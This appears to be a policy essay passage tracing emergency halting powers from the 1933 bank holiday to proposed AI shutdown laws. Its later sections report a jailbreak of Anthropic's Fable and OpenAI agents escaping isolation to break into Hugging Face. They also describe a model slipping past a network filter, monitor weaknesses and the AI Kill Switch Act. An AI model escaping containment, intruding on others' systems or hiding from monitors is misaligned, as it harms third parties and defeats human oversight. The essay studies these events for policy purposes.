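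The Federal Reserve Board's figures for 31 May are consistent with such a bias. Licensed member banks had held an average of $4.8 million in deposits at the end of 1932, compared with $1.6 million for unlicensed ones. Outside the New York district, which had a few giant banks, licensed banks were still about twice as large as unlicensed ones. But large banks may simply have been healthier. The regional pattern seems to reflect where the crisis was worst more than political favour. In the Chicago district, which included most of Michigan, 38 per cent of member banks still had no licence, compared with 5 per cent in the Dallas district.

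There was clearer reason for suspicion in Philadelphia, where a private banker helped decide which of his competitors could open. Dighe does not report that the banker abused this position, but a closed bank would have found it very hard to show abuse because it had no published standard to compare its treatment against. Wyatt defended the secrecy in a 1944 letter, asking what would have happened to public confidence if the government had revealed the formula it finally used to decide which banks were sound.

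## The legal authority for the bank holiday and its later uses

Roosevelt had no clear legal power to close the banks in March 1933. He relied on a law written for the First World War. Three days after the closure began, Congress approved it and extended the law to any national emergency a president declared. Banks began to reopen within a week, but the extended power lasted until 1977.

### A wartime law in peacetime

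Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917 to control wartime dealings between people in the United States and foreign countries. Under section 5(b), the President could "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions in foreign exchange and the export or earmarking of gold, silver and currency. (Earmarking means setting gold aside for an owner, such as a foreign central bank.) A 1918 amendment extended the President's power to cover hoarding and melting.

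This was a weak basis for closing every bank in the country. The United States was at peace in 1933, and the words Roosevelt quoted in his proclamation covered gold, currency and foreign exchange but not ordinary loans. The power may also have lapsed. In *United States v. Lane* (1963), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York read the 1918 amendment as limiting it to the war and the two years afterwards. But when Congress resolved in March 1921 to treat the war as over for the purposes of many wartime laws, it expressly excluded the Trading with the Enemy Act, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Trading with the Enemy Act*. A lawyer could therefore argue that the power had survived.

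Hoover's advisers first considered using section 5(b) in January 1932, according to a history published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Awalt recalled that Hoover's attorney general, William Mitchell, called the authority "weak, a mere shoe string". Mitchell advised Hoover to act only if everyone consented and Congress would pass emergency legislation.

Hoover offered to close the banks from 3 to 5 March if Roosevelt promised to call Congress into session. Roosevelt thought Hoover already had ample authority, and would not commit himself before taking office. Officials also drafted a resolution that might have settled the question of legal authority in advance. Congress was to pass it on the night of 3 March, but the Senate adjourned without acting on it.

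Roosevelt's proclamation closely followed a draft that Mitchell had prepared for Hoover. It declared a "national emergency", although section 5(b) did not yet mention one. The legal basis was no stronger than it had been two days earlier, but Roosevelt had largely met Mitchell's condition by summoning Congress for 9 March.

### What Congress approved on 9 March

The first section of the Emergency Banking Act "approved and confirmed" the orders that the President and the Treasury secretary had issued under section 5(b) since 4 March. Its wording, "heretofore or hereafter taken", also covered orders they had not yet issued. The second section rewrote 5(b) so that a president could use it in wartime or "during any other period of national emergency declared by the President". It also let him control payments by banks.

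Members of Congress could reasonably judge the closure, since the banks had been shut all week and the effects were plain, but they could not judge orders that nobody had written yet. They also did not need to cover every future emergency to deal with this one. Senator Gore suggested that the law last only for that session of Congress, which would have left time to consider a permanent one properly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In *Pike v. United States* (1965), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cited Gore's suggestion as a sign that Congress had understood the power to be permanent.

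A broad law with an end date would have met the needs of the emergency. The best defence of the broad wording is that Congress had only a few hours and nobody knew what form the panic would take next, so a narrow law might have failed within days. But legislators had barely had time to read the bill, which gave them good reason to want to review it later.

### How courts judged the closure

Courts disagreed about whether the closure had been legal before Congress approved it. In *Anthony v. Bank of Wiggins* (1938), Mississippi's highest court upheld a foreclosure sale that a bank had held on the day of the proclamation, because the President had no authority to close the bank that day and Congress could not later make a lawful sale unlawful. A federal appeals court wrote in 1936 that, before Congress acted, it was assumed that the proclamation had a sound basis in statute and that banks had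 to obey it. Notes to the U.S. Code's *Ratification of acts of President and Secretary of the Treasury* summarise both rulings.

The Third Circuit's *Smith v. Witherow* (1939) concerned the First National Bank of Darby, Pennsylvania. The bank had stopped paying its existing depositors in February 1933, two weeks before the national closure, and never received a licence to reopen. At that time, shareholders in a failed national bank could owe its creditors an additional amount up to the face value of their shares. The executors of a man who had owned 85 shares refused to pay, arguing that the government had ruined a solvent bank by keeping it shut and then running it at a loss.

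The judges replied that the bank had been insolvent since it closed its own doors, whatever its balance sheet showed. They also upheld the closure as a reasonable response to the crisis, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. A bank that had stayed open until 6 March would have had a stronger case, because its shareholders could have blamed the government for closing it.

The harshest judgement came from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California in *United States v. Briddle* (1962), which called the proclamation "clearly unauthorized" when Roosevelt issued it, although the public had "cheerfully accepted" it. Judge Mathes accepted that Congress had cured the defect on 9 March. On that view, the government closed the banks unlawfully for about three days, and Congress supplied the missing authority before anyone could have won a lawsuit over the closure.

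### How a four-day order lost its end date

The first proclamation was due to expire at the end of 9 March. That night Roosevelt issued a second, Proclamation 2040, which continued the closure "until further proclamation by the President" (Roosevelt 1933, *Proclamations*). The closure would no longer end automatically, so the banks would stay shut unless he acted.

Roosevelt never issued a proclamation ending the closure outright, so each bank that the Treasury licensed to reopen was legally an exception to a closure still in force. On 30 December 1933 he released banks outside the Federal Reserve System from the proclamations, but member banks remained under them. Until the end of 1945, the Treasury had to license each new member individually, even a bank founded long after the panic.

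President Truman released the member banks from licensing in a proclamation dated 7 April 1947 and backdated to 15 March, fourteen years after most of them had reopened (Truman, 1947). He kept the bans on paying out gold without the Treasury's permission and on letting customers withdraw currency "for hoarding". By then, licensing probably required little more than paperwork from banks. The orders on gold, which rested on the same section 5(b), did more harm because people could go to prison for breaking them.

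### Gold, war and investment abroad

*Executive Order 6102* (Roosevelt, 1933) declared on 5 April that the banking emergency "still continues to exist" and banned the hoarding of gold. People had to exchange their gold for other money by 1 May. On 28 August, *Executive Order 6260* (Roosevelt, 1933) declared an emergency again and replaced the April order with a more comprehensive one. Anyone who deliberately held gold without a licence, outside certain exceptions, faced up to ten years in prison.

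Campbell challenged the August order after demanding 27 gold bars he had stored with Chase National Bank. In *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank of City of New York* (1933), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held, as judges did in other cases, that the ban on possession exceeded the President's power. Congress responded in January 1934 by approving everything the President had done under the 1933 act.

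Roosevelt used section 5(b) again as war approached, freezing Danish and Norwegian assets in April 1940 after Germany invaded both countries. Congress approved the order on 7 May and rejected an amendment that would have ended its approval a year later. In December 1941 Congress re-enacted the power in the First War Powers Act. That act limited the President's power to censor communications to "the present war", so Congress plainly knew how to set an end date. But as the Ninth Circuit pointed out, the act set no such limit on section 5(b).

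After the war, prosecutions for holding gold raised the question of whether an emergency could end without anyone declaring it over. A jury convicted Harold Bauer of possessing gold bullion in 1954, and the trial court sentenced him to 90 days in prison. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bauer v. United States* (1957), Judge James Fee wrote that people should discard emergency rules when normal conditions return, "lest we grow used to them as the fittings of ordinary existence". But the appeals court declined to declare the emergency over and told the trial court to consider the question. In *Briddle*, Mathes found it "too clear for debate" that the 1933 emergency had ended long before 1962, and dismissed the charges.

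By then presidents had tied the gold order to a different emergency, which Truman had declared on 16 December 1950 over the Korean War and the spread of communism. Dwight Eisenhower cited it in November 1960 when he confirmed the 1933 gold order, and John Kennedy did the same in July 1962. In *Lane*, a judge in New York accepted that emergency as a basis for the order and refused to dismiss charges over about $7,500 worth of gold. He did so even though, on the day Truman declared the emergency, the White House had published a list of more than fifty laws that the declaration brought into operation, and section 5(b) was not among them.

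In *Pike* (1965), the Ninth Circuit also sided with the government, upholding two defendants' convictions under an order that Roosevelt had issued because of a bank panic. The government conceded that the banking crisis had ended long ago, but the judges held that any declared emergency was sufficient, and disapproved *Briddle*.

Their reading fits the statute better than Mathes's does, since Congress had written "any other period of national emergency". But his objection to the outcome is still a good one. The government argued in *Briddle* that the newer orders were mainly a response to gold leaving the country, yet their formal basis was the communist threat. A president could use one open-ended emergency to deal with an unrelated problem without having to declare that problem an emergency.

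On 1 January 1968, Lyndon Johnson cited Truman's 1950 emergency and used section 5(b) to limit how much American companies could invest abroad, to reduce the outflow of dollars. Presidents also relied on the section for sanctions against North Korea, Cuba, China and North Vietnam, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996). Richard Nixon cited trade laws when he imposed a 10 per cent surcharge on many imports in 1971. The government invoked section 5(b) only later, to defend the surcharge in court, as Chief Justice John Roberts recounted in a U.S. Supreme Court (2026) opinion.

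### The 1933 emergency in the 1970s

A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, according to Little at History.com. They were Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, Truman's of 1950 and two that Nixon had declared. The committee also found 470 statutes that gave a president extra powers in an emergency.

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president must now publish any declaration of emergency, send it to Congress, name the statutes he intends to use and report regularly on how he uses them. The emergency ends after one year unless he renews it. The act also cancelled the powers officials held because of the four old emergencies, but it spared section 5(b). The State Department had asked for this because the sanctions on the four communist countries had no other legal basis.

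The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block or regulate foreign transactions and property after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Congress then limited section 5(b) to wartime again, although existing sanctions could continue if the President renewed them each year. Congress still did not formally end Roosevelt's emergency, apparently because it believed only a president could. The Treasury removed his two proclamations from the regulations in December 1982, describing the measures as "obsolete for many years".

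| Measure | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of all banks | 6 March 1933 | First reopenings on 13 March 1933 | 1 week |
| Licensing of Federal Reserve member banks | 10 March 1933 | 15 March 1947 | 14 years |
| Ban on hoarding gold | 5 April 1933 | 31 December 1974 | Almost 42 years |
| Section 5(b) available in peacetime emergencies | 9 March 1933 | 28 December 1977 | Almost 45 years |
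| Bank holiday proclamations in the regulations | 6 March 1933 | 16 December 1982 | Almost 50 years |

The bank holiday was short for most depositors, but the legal authority behind it outlasted the closure. Officials wanted the banks open, and every day of delay hurt businesses and voters. Officials faced no comparable pressure to give up the authority, which did not affect most people while it was unused and was convenient for each new president. The authority would have needed its own end date, which Congress did not set.

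Some members of the militia movement have gone much further and claimed that the 1933 act began a permanent, unconstitutional dictatorship. The clause approving the President's past and future orders remained on the books, which made the claim seem somewhat plausible. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the clause covers only orders issued under section 5(b), which a president can no longer use in peacetime.

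### Whether yearly renewal is a real limit

Under the 1976 act, an emergency that everyone has forgotten lapses, which prevents one of the problems the Senate committee found. By January 2019, 27 of the 58 emergencies that presidents had declared since 1979 had ended and 31 remained in effect, according to Fortune (2019).

But the President can renew an emergency just by issuing a notice, without a vote in Congress. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran on 14 November 1979. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list dated June 2026, shows that this emergency was last renewed on 5 November 2025, almost 46 years later. That is more than three times as long as the SEC's longest series of trading suspensions, although the law expressly permits renewals of national emergencies.

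The number of emergencies in effect has also risen:

| Date | Emergencies in effect | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 4 | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2019 | 31 | Fortune |
| February 2021 | 38 | Federation of American Scientists (2021) |
| April 2022 | 40 | Casey and Wilhelm (2022) |
| By March 2026 | 48 | The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* |

Presidents declared an average of about seven emergencies per four-year term between January 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. Donald Trump declared that many in the first month of his second term.

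These totals overstate how much of American life depends on emergency powers. In April 2022, 37 of the 40 emergencies cited the 1977 act, the basis of most modern American sanctions. A president must declare an emergency to use that act, and sanctions often need to last for years, so many of the renewals are routine foreign policy under an emergency label. A yearly renewal is therefore weak evidence that anyone has reconsidered whether an emergency still exists.

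Congress has little power to end an emergency that the president wants to continue. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two houses end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes were unconstitutional, Congress replaced them with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The president can therefore continue an emergency on his own unless two thirds of both houses vote to override his veto.

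The latest ruling on the 1977 act did not change that arrangement. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The government had cited Nixon's surcharge, which a specialised appeals court had upheld under section 5(b) in 1975. The Court replied that one limited ruling could not have given the words "regulate" and "importation" a settled meaning that included taxes.

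In a part of the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that only two other justices joined, Roberts noted that dozens of emergencies under the act were still in effect. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The court narrowed what a president can do during an emergency. But it did not decide whether Trump's emergencies were genuine or how many times a president may renew one, so a president can still keep an emergency going.

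Roberts also listed trade laws in which Congress had set much firmer limits. One lets a president impose an import surcharge of up to 15 per cent for no more than 150 days, unless Congress passes a law extending it.

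## AI systems halted in 2026 and the halting powers proposed

Congress had passed no law for halting an AI system, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using two models made by the AI company Anthropic, much as Roosevelt had used a wartime trade law to close the banks. OpenAI, a rival company, halted its own work several times that year under rules it had written. In July two members of Congress introduced a bill to create a power specifically for halting AI systems, but the bill sets no end date for emergency orders.

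### The June directive to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, had classifiers (smaller AI systems) that blocked requests for help with dangerous work such as cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organisations for defending computer systems.

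At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The legal scholar Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the government has neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis. He cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

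The directive covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It argued that no company could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so holding every company to that standard would stop nearly all new releases.

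Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it. If the tests were accurate, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could use another model. Officials might still have worried that a method that worked on a minor task would lead to one that worked on more serious tasks, since Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos. Without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell whether that was their reason.

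Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The directive had no stated end date, and the government lifted it in stages. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos again. It removed the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day, nineteen days after switching it off. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, a minor inconvenience for users that continued after the halt ended.

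The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old safeguards too, the case for an immediate halt looks weaker, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

When it announced Fable's return, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. It said the commitments partly continued existing work, and did not say that officials had demanded them. But a company that doesn't know what will end a halt has a reason to offer more than a fix for the problem that prompted it. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

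That summer the government also asked OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI complied under protest, according to Perez, who traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. The government issued no order, and a request of this kind leaves a company without one to challenge. An executive order signed earlier in June had dealt with advanced AI, but its section on new models expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

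### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI's most serious incident began in July 2026 during a test of how well its models could hack, run with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

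OpenAI halted several kinds of work that summer and autumn:

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model, by July | Unsafe behaviour that earlier tests had missed | Staff use of a model built for long tasks | OpenAI restored limited access in July |
| Research systems, July | The Hugging Face attack | Runs of advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Case by case, under new controls |
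| Training pause announced on 18 August | The attack, and signs that a new model, Astra, might be critically dangerous at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| September pause | A model's escape to the internet during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | On 1 October |

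Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it accordingly. Tarre (2026) reports the first halt in the table in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports the next two.

OpenAI decided when to begin and end each halt. It announced the two-week pause only after it ended, so outsiders cannot tell whether two weeks was a limit set in advance or just the time the work took. The hold on the largest run had no end date. OpenAI said it would first run smaller experiments to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

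In August the company also described a rule for future stops. Automated monitors would check its models' activity, and the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert was among the most serious, staff would then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and they were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. The monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

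The monitors relied partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune (2026) cited research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

On 20 September a research model escaped while practising searches on a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and used it to consult an outside chatbot about the question it was trying to answer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed,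 and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

Detection was faster than OpenAI's target, but stopping the model took about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed for a decision. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety case, its written argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Once that assumption failed for one run, OpenAI had reason to doubt it for the others.

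OpenAI announced the wider pause on Friday 25 September. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and it expected to have to pause again. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the government was unlikely to prolong the halt.

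OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gave the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI was to confirm that the gap was closed and do more adversarial testing. It would not resume training the model that escaped and planned to start a new one instead. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the stronger containment and reported that the company's own models, when set to attack it, had escaped from hardened virtual machines (sealed-off simulated computers) and found new routes to the internet. But OpenAI published this post on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, too late to help outsiders judge whether the conditions had been met.

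OpenAI now has a central system for stopping models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That speed would have removed most of the two and a half hours in September, but not the 18 minutes before them, because the 35 seconds begin only when a person or another system decides to act. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if the system itself breaks down, whereas in September a broken shutdown mechanism had left the model running.

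### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. They cited the Hugging Face attack and the June directive, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the attack probably helped the sponsors make their case more than it shaped the text (US House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

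The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year. The department would also require these companies to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which is also the trigger for an emergency order.

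Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

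Only the second requires any harm. Read literally, the third would cover a programming agent that hid a failed test from monitoring software. The trigger is narrower than the sponsors' description. They wrote that the government could order a shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the text the Secretary of Homeland Security must first determine that an incident "has occurred". The phrase "credible risk" appears only in a provision about the controls that companies might have to build.

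Once the secretary has made that determination, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. For a minor incident, that might mean suspending one account. The proportionality rule matters a great deal because such minor incidents can trigger an order, although under the bill the secretary applies the rule first and a court reviews that decision later.

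A company under an order would have to preserve records of what the system did and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Preserving the weights makes a shutdown reversible and saves evidence for investigators. The company would notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and officials would check. The secretary would report to Congress on the order and the finding behind it, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require anyone to publish it. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. It would get a hearing before paying a fine, but would have to shut down its model before any hearing.

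Suppose the secretary orders a shutdown at noon on Monday 1 March. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, so its petition is due by noon on Wednesday. If it files then, the secretary has five days to answer, until noon on Monday 8 March. If no answer comes, the petition counts as refused under the bill. The model stays off throughout. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the court has no deadline for ruling.

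A fixed deadline for an answer is better than the four years Nano Magic waited for the SEC. But the secretary can meet the deadline by doing nothing, and the order stays in force. If silence ended the order instead, officials who wanted to keep it would have to give the case at least enough attention to write a reply.

More importantly, the bill as introduced sets no maximum length for an emergency order, requires no renewal and has no procedure for lifting an order once the company has fixed the problem. If the company in the example finished its repairs on 1 June, an order that was proportionate in March might no longer be, but the company's 48-hour limit would have expired in March and its 60-day limit at the end of April. It could ask the secretary to lift the order, and perhaps sue if the secretary refused, but it would first have to persuade a court that the refusal was a new decision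 open to challenge. A hospital that relied on the model could not appeal under the bill, because only the company has that right.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 would count

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense, because companies would stop looking for dangerous behaviour if finding it could get their product shut down. But it creates a difficulty for the sponsors, because the Hugging Face attack grew out of such a test.

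OpenAI could argue that its agents were under test throughout. The government could reply that the exclusion protects tests in a controlled environment, and that the agents left it when they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. But the bill defines red-teaming and not "structured testing", so a court might still accept OpenAI's reading, and it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

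The September escape happened in training, which is not obviously testing, so the exclusion may not apply. Loss of control requires a goal that nobody intended, though, and the model was trying to answer the question OpenAI had given it, so the escape may not qualify. Officials would have to argue that getting past the network filter was itself an unintended goal, or that the model had subverted a monitoring mechanism, even though the monitors caught it within 15 minutes. The model would also have to be large enough to count.

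The jailbreak behind the June directive would probably not qualify either. People had persuaded Fable to do something its safeguards should have blocked, and no reported harm came near the bill's threshold. Officials might argue that Fable acted against the developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which is one of the bill's examples of loss of control, but they would still have to show that the system was pursuing an unintended goal. The sponsors said their bill addressed the problems caused by both incidents, but the government could not be confident of using the bill as introduced in either case.

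Congress had not enacted any federal law for stopping AI systems by early October, when Perez completed the second version of his study.

### Proposals to slow development

Other proposals concern how fast companies build new models. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies and agreeing on checkpoints as models reached new levels of ability. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the plan the same day. Perez observes that these ideas leave open who may stop a system that is already running, and on what evidence.

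In November Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further. It outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help to build its successor. Unlike an order under the Kill Switch Act, the wait would have a rough length from the start. It would also apply before anything had gone wrong, so no official would need to prove an incident had occurred. Someone would still have to decide which models were powerful enough to trigger the wait, and a company that wanted to avoid it would have a reason to dispute how its model was measured.

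### How rarely anyone stops a harmful system

Few laws require companies to be able to stop their AI systems. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping systems in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. Perez objects that such provisions rarely specify who may press the button, when they may press it, or what counts as a safe state afterwards.

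Perez also examined what had happened in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of the 1,480 incidents recorded up to May 2026 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the other 1,400 from the same instructions, and he settled their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

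| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

In about 80 per cent of cases, nothing stopped the system. When something did, it was usually an institution. In 2016, for example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it, after it began producing racist messages. Automatic cut-offs, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for 13 per cent of the stops.

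The 80 per cent figure depends partly on what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall collided with a small child and kept patrolling. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop because the harm was already done. An incident database will also miss many systems that someone stopped in time. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often dangerous AI systems in general go unstopped.

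Perez then asked what could have stopped each of the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 cases someone already had the means and did not use them. The other 632 could have been stopped, but something necessary was missing. In 506 of those cases, the missing piece was legal or institutional authority, not technology. For instance, American courts kept using the COMPAS program to assess defendants' risk of reoffending after critics had documented its errors and racial bias, because no institution existed to review and withdraw it.

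This is the study's main argument for new halting powers, and it rests on the study's least certain judgements. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in five. As a matter of policy, he classified deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, although he accepts that no reliable technology exists to screen them out beforehand. Classifying them as a technical problem would considerably weaken the result.

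The finding is reversed for agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision and most worry the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act. In 35 cases involving these systems, a stop was possible but absent, and the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. Even if a perfectly drafted law had let an official order those 30 systems to stop, nobody would have had the means to carry out the order in time. The September escape was similar, since a person at OpenAI knew about the problem within 18 minutes and had full authority to end the run.

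Even this evidence is of little use for judging the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic now build. Only six of the 30 technical cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Among all 1,213 incidents, Perez found only two systems that resisted being stopped. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic after its operators tried to correct it. His data end in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack.

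Perez's proposals follow from both kinds of gap. He would require companies to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. He would let officials send emergency orders to the providers of the infrastructure an agent runs on, because stopping it in one place may leave it running in another. He would give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence on which a stop depends. He also wants fallbacks that do not rely on AI, in case a stop fails.

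## What the financial record suggests for a power to pause AI

Congress has never given anyone a time-limited power to stop an AI system, so any lesson from markets and banks is an inference. The rules on giving reasons for a halt and on renewing it would work well for AI. Triggers are harder to copy because a share index is public, while a model's dangerous abilities are often in dispute. Expiry is also harder to copy, since a panic can pass by itself during a halt but a model will be just as capable when the halt ends.

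### A public index and a disputed jailbreak

Anyone with a price feed can confirm that the S&P 500 has fallen 7 per cent, but in June 2026 the government and Anthropic could not agree on what Fable had done or whether it mattered. On the day of the directive, Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Two days later a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, saying this had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). By the Monday more than 100 cybersecurity experts wanted the directive reversed (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*).

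Nobody can measure recklessness or trust the way an exchange measures a price, so an order on those grounds is much closer to an SEC suspension, which rests on the commissioners' opinion, than to a circuit breaker. The AI Kill Switch Act has a slightly firmer trigger, which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a risky action that the developer did not intend. Engineers can usually establish what a system did, but people will still argue about what its developer intended and how risky the action was.

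A common scale could narrow the disagreement over jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily other people could find it.

The June jailbreak would probably have received mixed scores. On Anthropic's tests it added almost nothing to what weaker models could do, but it took little effort, since it was an ordinary request to fix some code. The company has not published a rule for combining the four scores. A sensible rule would require a gain in ability before treating a jailbreak as an emergency, because one that only lets people do what they already can is not an emergency, even if it is easy to use.

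AI companies have an interest in a jailbreak scale that rarely justifies stopping them. Exchanges have a similar interest when they draft circuit-breaker thresholds, which is one reason the SEC must approve those thresholds. A government could also require regulatory approval for a jailbreak scale, but it would need a different test for a model that escapes or hides what it is doing.

### Circuit breakers for AI agents

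Some AI activity is as easy to count as share trades. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that human-level general ability might first emerge from many specialised agents working together. It proposes keeping such agents in a controlled online market, where they would buy services from one another and the operator could record every transaction.

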